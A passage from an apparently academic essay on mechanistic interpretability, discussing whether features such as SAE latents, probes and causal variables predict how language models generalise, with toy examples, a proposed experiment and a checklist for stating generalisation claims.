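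Feature-based methods can also depend on labels from the new data, as the search for latents that recognise answerable questions did. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that current interpretability methods have difficulty detecting generalisation failures, and discusses using internal analysis to generate targeted tests. This seems the most promising way to combine the approaches. For example, if a model has no head that tracks violations, a researcher has reason to test it on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, and the model's answers will show whether it classifies them correctly.

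### An experiment that would decide

To compare causal features, non-causal signs and whole-layer measures fairly, researchers would have to use each to predict the accuracy of the same models' own answers on new data. The parenthesis task is a good place to start because training hundreds of models on it takes little compute. Researchers would record each model's attention patterns, the shape of its last layer and its average score from counterfactual simulation on unlabelled new strings. They would fix all the prediction rules before checking any answers.

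The causal variable would be the hardest of these to find. In familiar strings, "equal numbers" and "properly nested" are always both true or both false, so swapping the state that represents one has the same effect as swapping the state that represents the other. The algorithm would therefore need a separate variable for whether a violation has occurred. Without it, even a perfect score on familiar swaps wouldn't show which rule the model follows.

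The researchers would then have to break the correlations that non-causal predictors may depend on. They could train some models with a penalty on hierarchical attention and others with a reward for it, and do the same for how spread out the clouds in the last layer are. If counterfactual simulation still predicted accuracy on new strings and the other measures no longer did, that would be good evidence that causal features are the better units for prediction. If attention patterns or cloud shapes predicted accuracy just as well across all these models, forecasters would have little reason to require causal features.

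Behavioural testers should also take part, with a fixed number of test strings that they choose before learning how the new data will differ. If their forecasts were the most accurate, knowing the features might still help explain or repair a model, but it would not be the best way to predict what the model will do.

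## Choosing the unit and stating what generalises

The best unit for forecasting may not be the best for steering a model or explaining how it works. Some researchers conclude that no unit is right for every purpose. Others object that two descriptions of the same network can't both be right if they give different predictions for untested inputs.

The value of a feature depends on the task. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) compare two projects that use information about which language a text is in, but in opposite ways. One removes this information from the text's representation so that a search can find relevant documents in any language. The other edits a model's activations to control which language it writes in.

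### Red and blue eggs and cubes

A toy example from the debate about features has a vision model sort pictures into red eggs, red cubes, blue eggs and blue cubes. Researchers examine one layer of the model on twenty pictures, and find that they can describe it in three ways:

- Two property features, one for colour and one for shape.
- Four object features, one for each type of object.
- Twenty memorised cases, one for each picture.

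All three descriptions fit the twenty pictures, and each has its uses. The two properties are like variables in a program. The four objects are like the groups software testers make of inputs that should behave alike, so that they can test a few from each. A list of cases is appropriate when a network has memorised something, such as the birthdays of celebrities. An SAE might produce any of the three, depending on the size of its dictionary.

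Now suppose we show the model a green cube. If the model uses two properties, its shape feature should still indicate a cube, so it should answer "red cube" or "blue cube". The four-object description gives no prediction until we specify how strongly each object feature responds to a partial match. The list of cases doesn't even cover a new picture of a red egg, unless we add a rule such as "answer as for the most similar picture".

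An invented example shows how much this can matter. In two networks, the earlier layers compute a colour value $r$, which is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and a shape value $s$, which is 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. The property network combines these values, so "red cube" scores $r+s$, "blue cube" scores $-r+s$, and so on. The object network subtracts 1 from each sum and replaces negative results with zero, so each of its four detectors responds only when both properties are present. In both networks, fur then adds 0.3 to the score for "blue egg", because furry objects were slightly more likely to be blue eggs in training.

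| Picture | Network | Red cube | Blue cube | Red egg | Blue egg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | Property | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Red cube | Object | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Furry green cube, with $r=0$ | Property | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.7 |
| Furry green cube, with $r=0$ | Object | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The two networks give the same answers for every red or blue egg or cube, with or without fur. But given a furry green cube, the property network is tied between the two cubes, while the object network classifies it as a blue egg.

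### Familiar properties in new combinations

Unlike a green cube shown to a model that has never seen green, the test cases in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) combined only familiar properties. The artificial training data might contain A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. Linear probes and SAEs both did badly on the missing combinations. A method that was given the true directions, and searched for the best explanation of each activation separately, recovered the properties almost perfectly.

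It is easy to see how a probe could fail here. Suppose the training pictures show either red furry objects or furry cubes that aren't red, and that redness, fur and cubeness have directions at right angles, each of length 1. The difference between the two average activations is

$$(\text{red}+\text{fur})-(\text{fur}+\text{cube}) = \text{red}-\text{cube}$$

A probe for redness that uses this direction outputs 1 for the red objects and −1 for the others. For a red cube it outputs 0, which doesn't indicate whether the cube is red, even though redness is present at full strength.

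Superposition makes the problem harder. Suppose a network can represent a million properties and 100 of them are present at once. Leaving out constant factors, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that a nonlinear readout needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096 dimensions. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether a model represents a property just because they use different readouts.

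In these experiments, the SAEs failed mainly because they learned the wrong directions. Keeping the same dictionary but replacing the encoder with a separate search for each input didn't close the gap. Someone who tracks an SAE latent on new data may therefore be tracking the wrong direction, even if the network itself handles the new combination well.

### Explanatory pluralism and its limits

Williams and colleagues defend explanatory pluralism, a general version of the view that the choice of unit depends on the purpose. It holds that scientific understanding often requires several models, each suited to a different aim. Biologists, for example, study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules. Someone studying how groups of neurons interact can treat a neuron's firing as a single event, while someone studying its mechanism looks at how ion channels open and close, and neither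 level is more real than the other.

Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. They see no good reason to assume that there is a single true list of features, so on their view it isn't necessarily a problem when a larger SAE dictionary splits one latent into several.

The comparison with biology also suggests a limit to pluralism. Accounts of a neuron and of its ion channels are both acceptable because they are compatible. If one predicted that the neuron would fire and the other that it wouldn't, at least one would be wrong. Likewise, a network can't answer both "blue egg" and "red cube" to the same picture. Descriptions that agree on the known data but disagree on new data can't all be true of the network, so testing how it generalises rules some of them out.

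A pluralist can reply that a description may not cover the new case. If researchers restrict the four-object description to the four known types, a green cube can't refute it. New data also can't distinguish between mathematically equivalent descriptions. For example, describing the property network using $r+s$ and $r-s$ instead of $r$ and $s$ would give the same predictions for every picture. And as grue shows, there will always be rival descriptions that differ only on inputs nobody has tested.

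Pluralism is therefore convincing as a view about levels of detail and equivalent descriptions, but it doesn't make a wrong prediction acceptable. Someone who wants to know what a model will do in unfamiliar conditions also needs at least one description that covers unfamiliar inputs.

### Stating what a result measures

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers deal with these ambiguities by stating three things:

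- The estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer their question.
- The intervention class, which is the set of changes they are allowed to make.
- The equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that their evidence can't tell apart.

In the example with eggs and cubes, the estimand could be the change in the score for "blue egg" when $r$ changes. If researchers can only swap in values from red and blue pictures, $r is always 1 or −1$, and the property and object networks give the same answers. If researchers can set $r$ to 0, they can tell the networks apart without finding a green picture, but real pictures may never produce that state.

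How finely the evidence must separate variables depends on the task, and so does the right unit. Suppose a method recovers $u=r+s$ and $v=r-s$, where $r$ represents colour and $s$ represents shape. This is enough to classify colour, because $u+v$ is positive for red and negative for blue, but not to edit colour by changing one number. A red cube has $u=2$ and $v=0$, while a blue cube has $u=0$ and $v=-2$. Changing only the red cube's $u$ to 0 gives $r=s=0$, which represents neither a colour nor a shape. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classification can tolerate this mixing, that steering needs related variables kept together in their own subspace, and that editing a single fact requires each variable to be recovered separately.

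They also sort claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which distinguishes three kinds of question. In their example, $h$ is an internal state, $y$ is whether the model refuses, and "do" means researchers set $h$ themselves.

| Kind of question | Example | Quantity | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the state predict refusal? | $p(y\mid h)$ compared with $p(y)$ | Refusal can be decoded from this layer |
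| Intervention | Does changing the state change how often the model refuses? | $p(y\mid \text{do}(h:=\tilde h))$ compared with $p(y)$ | The change has this effect on the tested prompts |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this prompt if the state had been different? | $y_{h\leftarrow\tilde h}(x_0)$ | The change would have worked for this prompt |

None of these results by itself supports a claim about new prompts. Even a correct counterfactual applies to only one prompt, unless researchers know enough about the model's structure to extend it to others. A stronger kind of causal evidence therefore isn't automatically better evidence of generalisation.

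For that, Joshi and colleagues turn to transportability, the study of when a causal effect found in one setting holds in another. In a simple case, the inputs fall into known kinds $z$, and the effect on each kind stays the same while the mix changes:

$$E_{\text{new}} = \sum_z p_{\text{new}}(z)\,E(z)$$

In the earlier example of a steering vector that works on some inputs and backfires on others, a researcher who knew the new mix of inputs could have used this formula to predict the lower average effect. The difficult part is showing that the effect on each kind of input stays the same and that the new data contains no other kinds.

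In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For instance, researchers who had only trained a probe often wrote that a model "encodes" a property. The exact proportion isn't reliable, because language models did the annotation, and when seven of them repeated it with the same instructions, their estimates ranged from 34% to 66%. Their agreement on how strong the claims were also fell below the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The paper classifies "encodes" inconsistently, as one of the strongest claims in its instructions for annotators but as a claim of association in its checklist for authors. The study is therefore better evidence that such verbs are ambiguous than that half the field overclaims.

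### Whether a finding carries over to other models

So far, "generalises" has meant that a unit in one trained model works on new data. Separately, a finding can generalise to other models. For example, if every network trained on Waterbirds relied on the background, that finding would generalise across models, even though none of the models would generalise to new backgrounds.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it means for two models to have the same mechanism. He lists five ways in which their parts could correspond:

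- Function: they do the same job.
- Position: they are in similar places, such as the middle layers.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relation: they interact with other parts in the same way.
- Configuration: they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

Trott considers a shared function the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same. The other kinds of correspondence can strengthen the case but aren't required, because two models may do the same job in different ways.

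He tested position and development using attention heads that look mainly at the previous token. He examined language models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each size that differed only in their random starting point. In all of them, such heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, and slightly earlier in the larger models. Their positions varied much more than their timing. In the smallest model, for example, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

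This is a deliberately easy case, because the models share a design and training data, and attending to the previous token is useful to almost any language model. Trott also measured which tokens the heads attend to, not what the heads contribute to the output, so his results don't establish that they have the same function. Even so, "this mechanism generalises across models" would be true here of when the heads form during training, and much less true of where they form in the model.

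### A proposed logic of inference

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, try to organise the whole process of getting from an observation to a claim about a mechanism. They draw on neuroscience, where researchers have faced many of the same problems. Their starting point is that every result depends partly on the method of measurement. They then advise researchers to:

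1. Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, and check whether a smaller or larger unit explains the behaviour better.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses.
3. Distinguish having some effect from having a particular role.
4. Find out how the different roles depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the choice of unit.

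Experiments on zebra finches show why disabling part of a system may not reveal that part's role. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden change seems to disturb other regions that can produce song without it. Ablations in language models are similarly hard to interpret, because later components can partly compensate for a removed attention head.

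Much of this advice is familiar. The causal ladder and Freiesleben's two conditions also separate information that is present from information that the system uses. The last step is the most useful here because it makes generalisation part of choosing the unit. Hu and colleagues cite work in which separately trained SAEs had different latents but the subspaces those latents occupied were reproducible, which would be a reason to make claims about the subspace instead of a single latent.

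However, searching for what stays the same can lead to empty descriptions. "The model answers from some cue in the picture" is true of the property network, the object network and every Waterbirds classifier, but it predicts almost nothing. A good unit must be stable and still rule out some behaviour. The proposal gives no guidance on how to balance these aims, or on what to do if one unit is stable across datasets and another across models. It also includes no new experiments and doesn't apply all five steps to any one model. For now it offers a sensible order in which to ask questions, which is less than the word "logic" suggests.

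### What a claim should specify

Together, these proposals and the earlier experiments suggest that a claim that a feature generalises should specify seven things:

- **Vehicle:** the internal state, its layer, and how researchers found it.
- **Content:** the property it is supposed to stand for, which researchers should name before they look at the new data.
- **Grain:** the level of detail, such as mathematics or algebra.
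- **Test:** whether the claim is about tracking, effects, a new readout or the model's own accuracy, and what the result is compared with.
- **Data:** where researchers found the unit, where they tested it, and which untested inputs the claim is meant to cover.
- **Readout:** whether the answer comes from the model's own later layers, an old probe or a new one, and what data any probe was fitted on.
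- **Models:** which trained models the claim covers.

Joshi and colleagues have their own checklist, which covers the quantity measured, the kind of evidence, the remaining alternatives and the scope of the claim, but has no separate entries for content and grain. Both deserve one because researchers can easily change them after a failure. For example, a researcher can rename the coffee latent once it responds to coffins, or switch from an algebra latent to a mathematics latent that still works.

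### One sentence, several claims

Consider the sentence "the model's answerability feature generalises", as someone might write it about the search for such latents in Gemma 2. It could mean any of the following:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Several latents chosen on SQuAD, with thresholds fixed there, recognise unanswerable sets of equations | Supported |
| Latents chosen in the same way recognise unanswerable yes-or-no questions | Not supported |
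| A linear probe trained on SQuAD recognises unanswerable questions about people's ages | Not supported |
| Layer 20 contains good latents for several of the new datasets, if researchers can use labels from those datasets to find them | Supported |
| Suppressing a latent makes the model attempt unanswerable questions in the new datasets | Requires an intervention |
| The model declines unanswerable questions as reliably in the new datasets as in SQuAD | Requires the model's own answers |
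| Other language models have latents that do the same job | Requires other models |

Some of these verdicts could change depending on what the latent represents. If it represents "the passage doesn't contain the answer", it would be correct not to respond to a question about somebody's age that comes without a passage. If it represents "nobody could answer this", not responding to that question would be a mistake. Lamsiyah and colleagues make a similar point about test design. A feature for a grammatical property should still respond when the words change, while a feature for a particular word need not.

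The claim about suppressing a latent also requires care with the vehicle. An SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of the original activation, so replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction makes two changes at once. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change to the original:

$$h' = h + D(z'-z)$$

Here $D$ contains the dictionary's directions, and $z$ and $z'$ are the strengths of the latents before and after the edit. If the model then attempts more unanswerable questions, reconstruction error can't be the reason.

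### The cost of precision

Testing two vehicles in two layers on five datasets, with tests for tracking, effects and a new readout, would take a lot of work and produce 60 results. If none of the effects were real and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, about three results would still look like successes. Researchers would have to say in advance which results mattered most, or correct for the number of tests.

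Precision can also make a claim less useful. A researcher could avoid every objection by claiming only that certain latents worked on certain examples, but this would only record past results. Anyone who wants to monitor a model needs to know which new inputs the latents will work on. The entry for data therefore has to include some untested inputs and a reason to expect the result to hold for them.

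Some researchers doubt that so much theory is necessary. In 2025 Neel Nanda and others argued for a pragmatic approach, which Joshi and colleagues discuss as the main alternative to their own. Researchers would choose a measurable task on which success would bring them closer to a practical goal, and judge their methods by results on that task, without having to show that they had found the network's true variables. Barez and colleagues are similarly cautious about theory. They define features without committing to a precise mathematical form, and treat existing methods as working approximations.

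Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practice task matters only if it rules out explanations that would fail on the real one. For example, a probe that catches lies in a test set may just recognise instructions to lie. This is a good reason to be specific about data and alternative explanations, but it doesn't show that every project needs a theory of what its features represent. Engineers can describe a probe by its error rate on specified traffic without saying what the model "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues praise a paper on probes in production for this restraint. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework can predict failures.
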